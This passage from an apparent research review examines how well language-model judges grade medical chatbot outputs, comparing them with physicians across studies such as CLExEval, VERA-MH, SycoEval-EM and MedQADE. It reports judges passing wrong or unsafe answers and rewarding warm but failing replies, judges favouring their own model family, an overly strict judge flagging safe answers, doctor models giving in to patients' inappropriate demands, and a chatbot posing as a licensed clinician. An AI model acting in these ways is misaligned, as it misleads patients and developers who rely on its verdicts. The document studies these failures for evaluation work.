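In CLExEval, average scores mostly hid the judges' tendency to approve wrong answers. The experts gave GPT-4o-mini's outputs 0.867 on average, and the other judges gave them 0.856. For HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, the averages were 0.699 and 0.786. A developer who saw only these figures might conclude that the judges were accurate about the first model and somewhat generous to the second. Most of the outputs were good, so the judges' scores for good outputs dominated the averages. The problem was visible only in the separate set of failures, where every judge approved about half or more of the outputs.

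Like plain accuracy, AC1 can be high for a judge that finds no errors. The confidence intervals in the German audit suggest that about 88 of the 710 letter sections contained a harmful error. A judge that passed all 710 would have an AC1 of about 0.86, slightly above the median of 0.84 for the real judges and far above the Qwen model's 0.517.

A test set containing only failures has the opposite weakness, because a judge that rejected everything would score perfectly on it. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) avoided both problems by pairing each failure with a correct version. The judges assessed the actions of AI agents in a simulated health-record system, such as looking up a potassium level and ordering a dose, rather than written answers. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient or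 a dose ten times too high. Six open-weight judges graded the originals and the copies separately.

The main measure, equivalent to P_c, was the share of faulty copies that a judge flagged minus the share of matching correct originals that it flagged. When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct originals and about the same share of the faulty copies, so their P_c was close to zero. Their flags were unrelated to the errors, although a test on faulty copies alone would have suggested that they caught more than half of them. When the judges also saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data from the record, P_c rose to 0.75 and the share of correct originals flagged fell to 6%.

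With all the information available, the judges on average caught 84% of the errors, including 98% of those involving the wrong patient. But they caught only 49% of the runs in which the agent misreported a value from the record, the closest equivalent to a hallucination in a clinical summary. A majority vote of the six judges did worse, catching 35% of these runs. In 9 of 40 explanations that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge noted that the value contradicted the record but still passed the run.

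MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while every other judge caught all nine. Nine cases are too few for a reliable rate, and errors inserted by a program may be easier or harder to spot than agents' own errors. Even so, MedGemma's overall results, with 78% of errors caught and 3% false alarms, do not show that it missed nearly half of the overdoses.

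## What do judges miss in conversations between patients and chatbots?

Hussain and colleagues tested OpenAI models as judges of mental-health chatbots. The judges missed between 85% and 98% of the hallucinated replies and accepted nearly all of the sound ones. This is a very clear case of agreeableness bias, but it comes from one study of single replies. The other evidence on patient chatbots concerns omissions and safety, where judges err in both directions.

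### What a conversation adds to the judge's task

The invented exchange from the start of this report shows what changes when a conversation continues. A woman who takes warfarin has had black stools for two days, and the chatbot has just told her that ibuprofen is safe for her.

A patient taking warfarin tells a chatbot that her black stools can't be a sign of bleeding because her last warfarin blood test was normal. The chatbot wrongly agrees that a normal result rules out bleeding. The test measures how slowly her blood clots, not whether her gut is bleeding. A judge that only checks whether the conversation supports each of the chatbot's statements will find support for this one in the patient's own message.

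Next she asks how much ibuprofen she can take. The chatbot answers that adults can take 400 mg up to three times a day. That is ordinary advice for a healthy adult, so a judge that sees only this question and answer has little reason to object. The advice is dangerous for her because of the warfarin she mentioned two messages earlier.

Then she writes that she feels dizzy and frightened. The chatbot thanks her for telling it, says that anyone would be worried, praises her for looking after herself and suggests that she lie down with a glass of water. No sentence in the reply is plainly false, but it doesn't tell her to get emergency care, which she needs because dizziness and black stools in someone who takes warfarin can mean serious blood loss. A judge may pass the reply because of its kind tone.

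*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) argues that single-prompt tests are not enough to establish clinical safety, because each reply can look harmless while the conversation as a whole is dangerous. Half of the studies described below still gave the judge one question and one answer, so their results show what judges miss even when the evidence is not spread over several turns.

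### Hallucinations in mental-health replies

Hussain and colleagues collected chatbot replies to mental-health questions and had clinicians, administrators, patients and carers label them. Three annotators from different groups had to agree on each label, and a senior expert settled disagreements. Besides the 87 hallucinated replies mentioned earlier, the annotators found 124 replies with omissions in a set of 3,368. The study also used a public dataset from the data-sharing website Kaggle. It has 994 question-and-answer pairs, of which 243 contain a hallucination and 511 an omission.

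The judges were GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, and o3 and GPT-5, both from 2025. Each received the user's message, the chatbot's reply and a prompt describing six kinds of hallucination, such as invented entities and false citations, but no reference answer. Each gave two scores from 1 to 10, one for hallucination and one for omission. Hussain and colleagues tried cut-offs from 2 to 9 and kept the one that gave the best F1.

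The TPR figures in the table follow from the published accuracy, recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct).

| Judge | Dataset | TNR, hallucinations | TPR, hallucinations | TNR, omissions | TPR, omissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | New | 9.3% | 100% | 66.7% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Kaggle | 1.6% | 99.9% | 48.9% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | New | 15.4% | 97% | 71.8% | 49% |
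| o3 | New | 7.6% | 98% | 85.6% | 24% |

GPT-4o-mini found about 8 of the 87 hallucinated replies in the new dataset (about 9%, confidence interval 5% to 17%) and about 4 of the 243 in the Kaggle set. It raised almost no false alarms in either dataset. GPT-5 did slightly better. The model o3, which reasons at length before it answers, did no better than GPT-4o-mini. P_c is 0.12 for GPT-5 and below 0.1 for the other two, compared with 0.21 for a typical judge in the Python study.

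A looser cut-off would not have helped these judges. The best cut-off was already 2, the lowest that Hussain and colleagues tried, so most hallucinated replies must have received a 1 or a 2 on a scale where 1 means "perfectly factual and accurate".

One published example suggests how a judge can go wrong. A user asked about magnetic brain stimulation for depression, and the chatbot began its reply by presenting itself as a licensed mental-health professional. The judge gave the reply a 2 and described it as mostly accurate. The medical information may well have been accurate, but the chatbot had invented a professional identity, which could lead a patient to trust it too much.

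Hussain and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on features such as the length of a reply, its punctuation and its hedging words. The classifier found 64% of the hallucinations, and 69% of its flags were correct. It did far better than the judges even though it cannot check facts, so the hallucinated replies in this dataset probably differ from the others in style as well as in truth. This is a reason for some caution about the labels.

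It is also unclear whose standard the labels represent. Individual members of the public and patients matched the consensus more closely (F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.62) than the licensed providers did (0.43). Hussain and colleagues suggest that personal experience of mental illness helps people assess such replies. Alternatively, the consensus may reflect what lay readers notice, in which case the judges failed to match a standard that many clinicians would not share. There were only 15 members of the public and nine providers, so the difference may not be reliable.

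The direct evidence on hallucinations is therefore limited to 330 hallucinated replies about mental health, three judges from one company and essentially one prompt. Worked examples in the prompt, and a detector built with experts' help, gave better results. None of the three judges is a 2026 model, and none had to follow a conversation, so these figures don't establish how often a current judge would catch the false reassurance about the warfarin test. The remaining studies measure something other than hallucination.

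### Omissions

The judges that were lenient about hallucinations were strict about omissions, although the same prompt asked for both scores. On the new dataset, GPT-4o-mini flagged 67% of the incomplete replies, but it also flagged 57% of the complete ones. Its P_c is 0.09 for both kinds of error, so it was equally poor at recognising each.

The result for o3 looks better than it is. Hussain and colleagues report in their text that o3 found every omission, with a precision of 18.6%, but their results table says it found 85.6% of them, with a precision of 20.2%. The accuracy in that table implies that about 18% of the replies had an omission. A judge that flagged every reply would therefore find all the omissions and have a precision of about 18%. If the figures in the text are right, o3 flagged almost every reply.

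The wording of the prompt may explain some of this strictness. Under it, missing counterpoints, alternative perspectives and anything else a comprehensive answer would need all counted as omissions, and most short replies lack something of that kind. The human labels, by contrast, were about missing information that mattered for the user's care.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined omissions in more detail, using two datasets of patients' questions. One of them, MedExpert, contains 108 questions that clinicians wrote about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, each with answers from five models. Clinicians listed what each answer left out and judged how much harm each omission could do. DeLucia and colleagues counted an answer as incomplete if at least one omission was more than mild. By this standard, 34% of the 540 answers were incomplete.

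The other dataset was 1,281 single questions and answers selected from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 synthetic health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Its labels are less direct. GPT-4.1 checked each answer against the clinicians' criteria, and an answer that met fewer than three-quarters of them counted as incomplete. By this standard, 77% of the answers were incomplete, even though they had been prepared as ideal answers, so an answer labeled incomplete was not necessarily unsafe.

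The judges were GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3-70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Llama with further medical training. They scored the answers in three ways:

- on a three-point scale for missing content
- on a five-point scale for potential harm
- against a checklist of points that the particular question called for

DeLucia and colleagues measured discrimination with AUC, the area under a curve that plots a judge's detection rate against its false alarm rate at every possible cut-off. It also has a simpler meaning. If someone picks one incomplete and one complete answer at random, AUC is the probability that the judge gives the incomplete answer the worse score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. For a judge that can only pass or fail an answer,

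AUC = (TPR + TNR) / 2 = (1 + P_c) / 2.

The judges had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.66. The highest, for GPT-5 Mini with the five-point scale on HealthBench, is equivalent to a P_c of 0.32. On MedExpert, where the labels came directly from clinicians, no combination of judge and scoring method exceeded 0.56, which is equivalent to a P_c of 0.12. Medical training gave OpenBioLLM no advantage. The checklist reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93 on HealthBench, but DeLucia and colleagues excluded those results because the judges used the same criteria that had produced the labels.

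A judge that can't tell complete answers from incomplete ones can still look very lenient or very strict. On MedExpert, Llama with the three-point scale found none of the incomplete answers. GPT-5 Mini with the checklist found all of them, but only 34% of its flags were correct. Since 34% of the answers in the dataset are incomplete, it must have flagged nearly every answer. Both had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. Changing the scale or adding worked examples mostly moved the judges between these extremes.

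The low AUCs matter to a clinic that wants a judge to pick out which answers clinicians should read. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have to read 90% to 92% of all answers. They would catch about as many by reading a random 90%.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge may correctly reject an answer without having seen the problem. DeLucia and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini to compare the judges' explanations with the clinicians' notes in 8,725 cases where both had found an answer incomplete. The core concern was the same in only 24.6% of these cases, while the concerns partly overlapped in 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%.

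In one case, a chatbot answered a question about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician thought the answer should have warned against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge also called the answer incomplete, but because it did not explain when to stop exercising or which conditions, such as pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), make lifting unsafe. The judge's points have some merit, but a developer who revised the chatbot to address them would still leave out the warning the clinician wanted.

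Comparing the explanations also suggested some reasons why verdicts differed. When a judge accepted an answer that the reference labels classed as incomplete, its explanation usually did not mention the missing point (49% to 77% of these cases, depending on the scoring method). When it rejected an answer labelled complete, it did so most often because the answer lacked useful but nonessential information (50% to 81%).

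These percentages depend on another judge, since GPT-5 Mini, one of the three models under test, classified the explanations. Two authors labelled examples to guide it. The cases also pool every combination of model and scoring method, so the same answer appears many times.

### Judges of whole conversations

VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to people who may be at risk of suicide. Belli and colleagues, most of whom work at the mental-health company Spring Health, use one model to play a user, following a description written by clinicians. A second model then judges the conversation on five points: whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks about them directly, takes appropriate action, validates the user's feelings and keeps safe boundaries. The judge rates each point "Best Practice", "Missed Opportunity", "Actively Damaging" or "Not Relevant".

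In an early trial, 15 licensed clinicians rated a small set of these conversations, with at least three clinicians rating each one. The judge chose "Best Practice" in 88% of its ratings, compared with 46% for the clinicians. The clinicians chose "Actively Damaging" in 7% of their ratings, and the judge never chose it. If only "Best Practice" counts as a pass, the published counts imply that the judge passed about 94% of what the clinicians passed and about 83% of everything else.

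The agreement rate alone would have hidden the judge's one-sided errors. The judge matched a clinician's rating about 48% of the time, while two clinicians matched each other only 43% of the time, so by that measure the judge was as good as a clinician. But a judge that answered "Best Practice" every time would have matched the clinicians in 46% of cases. The clinicians' disagreement makes it hard to say which individual ratings were wrong, but it doesn't explain why the judge's errors were so one-sided.

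The trial was small, and Belli and colleagues concede that the clinicians had little training in using the ratings. They do not name the model behind the early judge, although Claude Opus was the judge in their first tests of chatbots. They have since revised the rating guide and the judge, and they planned a larger comparison with better-trained clinicians. The 88% figure therefore applies to a prototype and may not hold for later versions of VERA-MH.

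### When warmth covers a failure

In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) compared three judges with a psychologist on 173 individual replies from longer conversations. The conversations followed 20 scripts of up to ten turns, in which a user's messages moved from friendly talk towards a crisis, growing dependence on the chatbot or a request for risky advice. The judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (both from 2026) and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each reply from 0 to 5 on six criteria.

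The table gives the average difference between each judge and the psychologist on four of the criteria. A positive number means the judge was more generous.

| Criterion | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis handling | −0.11 | −0.40 | +1.89 |
| Safety of advice | −0.75 | −1.04 | −0.04 |
| Safe boundaries | −0.64 | −0.53 | +0.49 |
| Empathy | +0.28 | −0.25 | +0.59 |

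Only the Gemini judge was clearly lenient in this test. The GPT and Claude judges were harsher than the psychologist on advice and boundaries. The largest difference from the psychologist was Gemini's 1.89 points on crisis handling, but it is based on about 11 replies.

In one conversation, which resembles the end of the invented exchange, the user was holding blades and had a parent nearby. The chatbot answered warmly and suggested a way for the user to steady themselves, but it did not mention emergency help or involve the parent. Gemini gave the reply 5 out of 5 for both crisis handling and empathy, while the psychologist gave it 0 for empathy.

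Warmth also swayed the other judges. The scoring guide capped empathy scores at 3 for replies whose kindness was only a performance, but in the cases of greatest disagreement, judges gave 4 or 5 to replies that the psychologist scored 1 or 2. Keeman and Keeman think this happens because developers train chat models to produce responses that people like, so the models learn to write warm replies and then reward warmth when they act as judges. They did not test this explanation.

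The judges were much better at noticing that a user was in crisis than at deciding whether the chatbot had responded well. The psychologist saw signs of a crisis in 12 of the 173 turns. Claude missed two of these and the other judges missed three each. All of them also flagged a crisis in turns where the psychologist saw none, from five turns for GPT to 15 for Claude.

Keeman and Keeman also report that Gemini scored replies from Google's own model 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. They attribute the whole gap to self-preference, but much of it is probably general leniency, because Gemini's scores across all the replies averaged about 0.7 points higher than the other judges' scores.

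The comparison has only one human rater, who helped design the test. He also described himself as tolerant of medical advice as long as it did not name a dose, so the stricter judges may sometimes have been right. Keeman and Keeman present the comparison as a reason to use a judge released by their own company, Keido Labs. They describe the results as directional until more raters take part.

### Giving in to the patient

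Judges can do very well on a whole conversation if the question is narrow enough. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model played an emergency patient who insisted on care that guidelines advise against: opioids for simple back pain, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or a brain scan for a low-risk headache. Some patients treated the decision as already made, and others cited a supposed new study. Nineteen models played the doctor in 1,425 conversations of ten exchanges each and gave in about 36% of the time.

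A jury of GPT-4o-mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each conversation by majority vote. Two physicians independently classified 95 of them. The jury's kappa on whether the doctor model had given in was 0.957 with one physician and 0.936 with the other. The physicians' kappa with each other was also 0.936.

This is close to the best result the test could have produced, and it shows that length alone does not make a judge fail. But the jury had an easier task than a judge of ordinary conversations. Peng and colleagues chose requests that were inappropriate by design, so the jury only had to see whether the doctor model agreed to the drug or the scan. In the warfarin conversation, a judge would first have to realise that the patient's claim about her blood test is false.

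The jury found more appropriate refusals than either physician did, with 53 among the 95 conversations compared with 47 and 42. To count as appropriate, a refusal had to address the patient's concern and offer an explanation, an alternative or advice on when to seek more help. The jury classed no conversations as avoidance, meaning that the doctor model neither agreed nor gave a clear answer, while the physicians classed five and ten that way.

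The jury missed avoidance partly because it decided by majority vote. Gemini classed 7.4% of the conversations as avoidance, which is between the two physicians' rates, but GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4 Fast classed none that way and outvoted it each time. A developer could trust this jury to count the models that gave in, but not those that refused well.

### Agreement between judges

When experts have not labelled the answers, a developer may use agreement between judges as a substitute. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, measured this agreement on answers to simulated mental health questions. The judges were three small open models, Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-13B. Each judge saw a single question and answer and decided whether the answer recommended managing the problem at home, visiting a medical service, or getting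 a laboratory test or a specialist's opinion.

The average kappa between judges on treatment advice was 0.118, barely better than chance. This is a poor result, because deciding whether an answer tells someone to see a doctor should be easier than checking whether its medical claims are true. The judges also reported different average numbers of hallucinations and omissions, but the kappa does not cover those.

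Llama accounts for much of the disagreement between the judges. It labeled nearly every answer as recommending both home management and a medical visit, and its agreement with the other judges was close to zero after correction for chance. OLMo and Qwen had a kappa of 0.48 on home management and 0.375 on tests and specialists. All pairs of judges agreed on at least 96% of the answers for tests and specialists, mainly because they rarely found such a recommendation.

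All three judges were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and there were no clinicians' labels to show which was right. Larger judges may well agree with each other more often, as the jury in SycoEval-EM did on its main question.

The disagreement was large enough to reverse a finding. Liu and colleagues compared the chatbot's answers to questions that gave little detail with its answers to more detailed ones. OLMo's verdicts showed the chatbot recommending a medical visit more often when the question had little detail, while Qwen's verdicts on the same answers showed it doing so less often. Both differences were statistically significant, so a developer who tested only one judge's verdicts would not have found out that the conclusion depended on the choice of judge.

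## Why do other studies find medical judges that match physicians, or are too strict?

Some medical judges have matched physicians, and others have been stricter. At the Mayo Clinic, a judge accepted 95% of a chatbot's right answers to surgical patients and rejected 90% of its wrong ones. In another study, a judge called 44% of answers unsafe, while physicians objected to 6.7%. No single difference between the studies explains all of these results, but a judge can look better or worse, and stricter or more lenient, depending on how many of the answers are wrong and how researchers choose the answers that physicians check.

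### Judges that agree with physicians

The Mayo Clinic study, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, used 1,285 real exchanges between 112 patients and AIVA, an assistant that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from a procedure. The exchanges took place between March and August 2026. Two physicians labelled each one independently and settled disagreements by discussion, consulting a third physician if necessary. They counted an answer as wrong if it was false, incomplete or missing, if it handled an emergency badly, or if AIVA took up a topic it was not meant to discuss.

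The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash (a Google model from 2025), sorted the exchanges into four categories, according to whether the question was within AIVA's remit and whether AIVA had handled it properly. It chose the same category as the physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. With the categories reduced to right and wrong, it accepted 878 of the 928 right answers (a TPR of 94.6%) and rejected 322 of the 357 wrong ones (a TNR of 90.2%). Its P_c is 0.85, close to GPT-4 Turbo's on trivia questions with an answer key.

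This judge had a lot of help: the guidance that AIVA had retrieved, a separate library of approved clinical material, a decision tree copied from the physicians' procedure, and worked examples. The researchers refined its prompt on 132 simulated questions, then left it unchanged for the real ones.

The judge rejected 50 right answers and accepted 35 wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Because these errors nearly cancelled out, its estimate of AIVA's share of right answers was close to the physicians' (71.1% compared with 72.2%). The totals support the study's conclusion that the judge did not systematically favour either verdict, but the judge accepted 9.8% of the wrong answers and rejected only 5.4% of the right ones. The totals were close because there were 2.6 times as many right answers as wrong ones.

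Some of the judge's 50 mistaken rejections may reflect a higher standard. In half of them, the judge's stated reason was that AIVA had given relevant information without answering the patient's exact question, such as one about timing. In ten, the reason was a generic instruction to call emergency services.

There are two reasons for caution about the 90.2%. AIVA and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share misconceptions. The figure also covers every kind of wrong answer, including missing ones, which are probably easier to recognise than false medical statements.

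Croxford and colleagues measured agreement on scores, using the intraclass correlation (ICC). Scores for a set of summaries vary because some summaries are better than others, and also because raters disagree about the same summary. In its simplest form, the ICC is the share of the variation that comes from the summaries:

ICC = variation between summaries / (variation between summaries + variation between raters of the same summary).

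Croxford and colleagues compared the median score from seven physicians with the median from seven runs of GPT-o3-mini and found an ICC of 0.818 (confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854), where 1 would mean identical scores for every summary. This is strong agreement, although medians smooth out individual mistakes, so one run and one physician would probably agree less. The median difference between the two sets of scores was zero, but the middle half of the differences ran from 0 to 1 point, and a statistical test showed that one set tended to be higher than the other (p < 0.001).

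This result is compatible with poor detection of hallucinations, because a judge can rank summaries much as physicians do on a nine-part rubric and still give a good score to the few that contain a serious hallucination. The ICC shows that GPT-o3-mini judged overall quality well, but it doesn't measure the TNR.

### MedQADE

The largest set of physician labels comes from *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces MedQADE, a collection of 3,800 question-and-answer sets based on flashcards that German medical students use. Five models filled in the one blank on each flashcard, producing 19,000 short answers. All ten physicians on the panel rated the answers to a core set of 200 questions. Two physicians rated the answers to each remaining question, and the tenth joined in when the two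 disagreed.

Nine judges graded the same answers in February and March 2026. The judges and the physicians had the same guidelines, and both had the flashcard's own answer for orientation. The guidelines counted plausible-sounding but medically wrong answers as incorrect.

The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the panel's majority verdict on the core questions. Individual physicians, each compared with the majority of the other nine, averaged 0.709. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.616, and the small model Gemma 3 4B reached 0.327.

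These figures limit how lenient Gemini 3 Flash can have been, even though they don't separate TPR from TNR. About 60% of the answers in MedQADE were wrong, and this judge disagreed with the physicians on 12.2% of the core answers. Even if every disagreement came from accepting a wrong answer, it accepted only about a fifth of the wrong answers. Its TNR must therefore have been roughly 80% or higher, far above the 25% of a typical judge in the Python study. However, the answers were mostly single terms, and Philipp and colleagues warn that the result may not extend to longer answers or clinical dialogue.

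MedQADE also tested whether judges favour their own model family. Of the five judges that had also written answers, four accepted their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points more often than judges from other families did, while Qwen3-4B accepted its own 4.4 points less often. Judges also favoured related models in five of six comparisons, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which judged Gemini 2.5 Flash more strictly than the other judges did.

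Self-preference is only one explanation for these gaps. They are measured against other judges rather than the physicians, so some may reflect general leniency, as with the Gemini judge in Keeman and Keeman's study. A model with no preference for its own style may also accept its own wrong answer because it repeats the same factual error when it grades. Whatever the cause, a developer who lets a model grade models from its own family risks an inflated score.

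The judges rarely abstained, although the guidelines allowed raters to do so if they lacked the expertise for a confident verdict. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers, and the two that agreed best with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never did. A clinic therefore could not use abstentions from these two judges to decide which answers a physician should read.

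### Judges that are stricter than physicians

In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), a jury of three frontier models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) scored diagnoses for 300 patients in South African public hospitals. Pairs of specialists had already diagnosed these patients and used their own diagnoses to score 330 other diagnoses, most of them written by models. The jury received the specialists' diagnoses and reasoning as the correct answer.

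On a scale from 1 to 5, the jury's models averaged 2.5 to 3.3 across the four criteria, while the physicians averaged 3.0 to 3.7. The jury's models rarely gave a 5. But the jury ranked the models that had written the diagnoses in nearly the same order as the specialists did, and a statistical adjustment that preserved each judge's order removed most of the gap in scores. Much of the jury's strictness therefore came from using the scale differently.

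Rouillard and colleagues also counted severe-risk errors, in which the specialists considered a diagnosis dangerous (a safety score of 1 or 2) but another rater scored it at least three points higher. The jury made this error in 4.2% of the dangerous cases, compared with 16.7% for other physicians who received the same information as the jury.

This is good evidence that the jury seldom mistook a dangerous diagnosis for a safe one, but weak evidence that it did better than physicians. The second group of physicians re-scored only 30 diagnoses, and their 16.7% comes from at most two errors. The jury's strictness also helped it on this measure, because a rater who generally gives low scores will rarely score a diagnosis three points higher than anyone else does. The measure does not count the opposite mistake of calling a safe diagnosis dangerous.

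Strictness was a bigger problem in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026). The study tested whether four 2026 models give overconfident answers when a case lacks essential information, and whether telling them to weigh the evidence first makes them more careful. The judge was GPT-5.4-nano, a small 2026 model. To check 120 of its verdicts, physicians judged the same answers without seeing those verdicts.

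The judge called 44% of those answers unsafe (about 53), while the physicians called 6.7% unsafe (8). The judge caught all 8, a TNR of 100%, but the physicians considered the other 45 answers it flagged to be safe, so its precision was 15%. It accepted only about 60% of the safe answers (its TPR), which is the reverse of agreeableness bias. The rates were similar on another set with a larger share of unsafe answers (6 of 66), where the judge caught all 6 and accepted 55% of the safe ones.

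The judge's verdicts on complete cases also look implausible. The judge was supposed to call an answer unsafe if it was too definite for the available information. But with the standard prompt, GPT-5.4-nano called 64% of answers unsafe when the case description left nothing out.

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that judges are too strict with consultation notes in a different way, because they mistake ordinary clinical reasoning for hallucination. In their example, a patient has burning stomach pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen daily for six months. The doctor never names a diagnosis, but the note lists peptic ulcer disease. The patient also says he takes Zestril, which the note records under its generic name, lisinopril. A judge with a literal prompt classed both the diagnosis and the generic name as hallucinations.

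On 100 consultations, the judge found an average hallucination rate of 35.2% with the literal prompt. A second version told the judge to accept reasonable inferences and medical synonyms, and also let it look up terms in medical databases. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. In the example, both versions caught an invented family history of cancer and a false allergy.

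The argument is convincing for synonyms, but the figures do not show that the second judge was accurate, because two raters can each object to a tenth of the statements without choosing the same ones. The second prompt also allowed the label "hallucinated" only after every reason to accept a statement had failed, which could have made the judge too lenient. The example note contains a statement that a lenient judge might wrongly accept. The patient said that he had smoked for about fifteen years, but the note records a "15 pack-year history", which would be true only if he had averaged a pack a day. The published list of judged statements does not include this one. The method's developers also work for a company, Augnito, so they have an interest in the results.

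### The share of wrong answers changes the apparent tilt

A judge's TPR and TNR don't necessarily change with the prevalence of errors, but most of the figures above do. The table applies the perioperative judge's TPR and TNR to three sets of answers. The first has the same error prevalence as the earlier 1,000-answer example, the second is the Mayo Clinic's own set, and the third resembles MedQADE.

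| Wrong answers in the set | Truly valid | Judge's estimate of valid | Precision of its rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5% | 92.5% | 88.3% | 58% |
| 27.8% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 87% |
| 60% | 40% | 43.7% | 96% |

The same judge would seem strict in the first set, neutral in the second and lenient in the third. Its two kinds of error balance when about 35% of the answers are wrong, which is close to the Mayo Clinic's 27.8%. The judge would underrate a better chatbot.

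The low prevalence of unsafe answers also partly explains the 15% precision in the evidence-sufficiency study. If 27.8% of the answers there had been unsafe, about half of GPT-5.4-nano's flags would have been correct. But prevalence can't explain why the judge rejected four in ten safe answers, because that rate is calculated only from safe answers.

### Reference answers, rubrics and the wording of the task

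The judges that agreed best with physicians all had substantial guidance. The perioperative judge had approved clinical material, Croxford and colleagues' judge had the patient's notes and five worked examples, and the MedQADE judges had a short correct answer. The judges of mental-health replies had no reference answer and missed most hallucinations. This suggests that references help, particularly when the judge can compare an answer with one correct term.

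Having a reference answer does not determine which way a judge errs, though. The CLExEval judges and Rouillard and colleagues' jury both had the correct diagnosis, but the CLExEval judges approved about half or more of the failures, while the jury was strict. The comparison is confounded because the jury consisted of frontier models and the CLExEval judges were small or older models.

The wording of the task can matter a lot. Changing the definition of a hallucination and adding the databases cut the hallucination rate on the same consultation notes by almost three-quarters. Both changes were made together, so the study cannot show how much the wording alone contributed.

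A judge's strictness doesn't depend simply on whether the prompt asks it to find errors or rate quality. Rouillard and colleagues asked for quality ratings and got strict ones. In the German audit, all the judges looked for errors in the same letters, but one passed 87% of the harmful sections and another passed 10%.

Afrasyab provides a cleaner comparison of judges. Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model from a different company, graded 3,534 of the same answers with the same rubric as GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4-nano rated 1,147 answers unsafe that Claude rated safe, and the reverse happened 15 times. The study's main result also depended on the judge. The cautious instruction reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano as judge and by 13.1 with Claude.

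Two physicians reviewed 46 of the answers on which the judges disagreed in this way, and agreed with Claude every time. This shows that GPT-5.4-nano was too strict, but not whether Claude catches unsafe answers, because the additional set the physicians reviewed contained only one unsafe answer that Claude had graded.

The rubric may have allowed two definitions of an unsafe answer. In the paper's introduction, an answer is unsafe if it neither states its uncertainty nor asks for the missing information. In the methods section, either failing alone appears to be enough. A judge that followed this wider definition would flag many sensible answers.

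### Which answers physicians label, and who the physicians are

The way a study chooses answers for human review can make a lenient judge look accurate. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026), a jury of open-weight models graded 6,400 chatbot answers to questions about eye problems, with a reference answer for each question. An ophthalmologist and a trainee then rated 640 of them. On factual accuracy, the jury agreed with the ophthalmologist (kappa 0.788) more than the trainee did (0.664).

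The published accuracy figures imply that the jury rejected only about 296 of the 6,400 answers. Bulla and colleagues wanted a sample with similar numbers of accepted and rejected answers, so it must have included most of the rejected answers but only about one in 18 of the accepted ones. Any wrong answers the jury missed were among the accepted ones, most of which no human read.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. The jury and the ophthalmologist disagreed on about 67 of the 640 answers. Suppose the jury had accepted an answer the ophthalmologist considered wrong in half of these cases. The jury's TNR within the sample would be about 89%. But if accepted answers outside the sample were wrong as often as those in it, the jury would have missed nearly 600 wrong answers in the full set and caught about 260, a TNR of roughly 30%.

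That estimate assumes that the researchers drew the accepted answers at random and that all of the ophthalmologist's objections were correct. The two humans disagreed on 16% of the sample, so some of those objections may have been wrong, and the real TNR could be much higher. Even so, the kappa of 0.788 doesn't show that the jury would catch most wrong answers in ordinary use.

The ophthalmologist had also written the reference answers, with a language model's help on the wording, which may be one reason the jury agreed with him more closely than the trainee did. Rouillard and colleagues' specialists likewise scored diagnoses against their own diagnoses. When experts score against their own answers, high agreement partly shows that the judge faithfully applied one expert's view, which another expert might not share.

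Human labels can also make a judge look too strict. In one of the South African cases, the specialists gave a low safety score because they thought a tuberculosis diagnosis was missing, although it was there. In another, they considered the patient's age, which the jury had not received. One of the three physicians in the evidence-sufficiency study called 88% of the answers in one set unsafe, after calling 6% unsafe in another. Afrasyab excluded that physician's labels for the 88% set because the explanations were nearly identical. When unsafe answers are rare, a few such decisions can change a judge's apparent precision considerably.

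### One model, very different results

Newer judges tend to do better, but model generation doesn't explain why the studies differ. The perioperative judge that nearly matched the physicians dates from 2025, while the overly strict GPT-5.4 Nano dates from 2026. In MedQADE, which gave every judge the same answers and guidelines, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians better than Gemini 2.5 Flash did (0.694 compared with 0.595). OpenAI's smallest models barely improved, from 0.541 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.560 for GPT-5.4 Nano.

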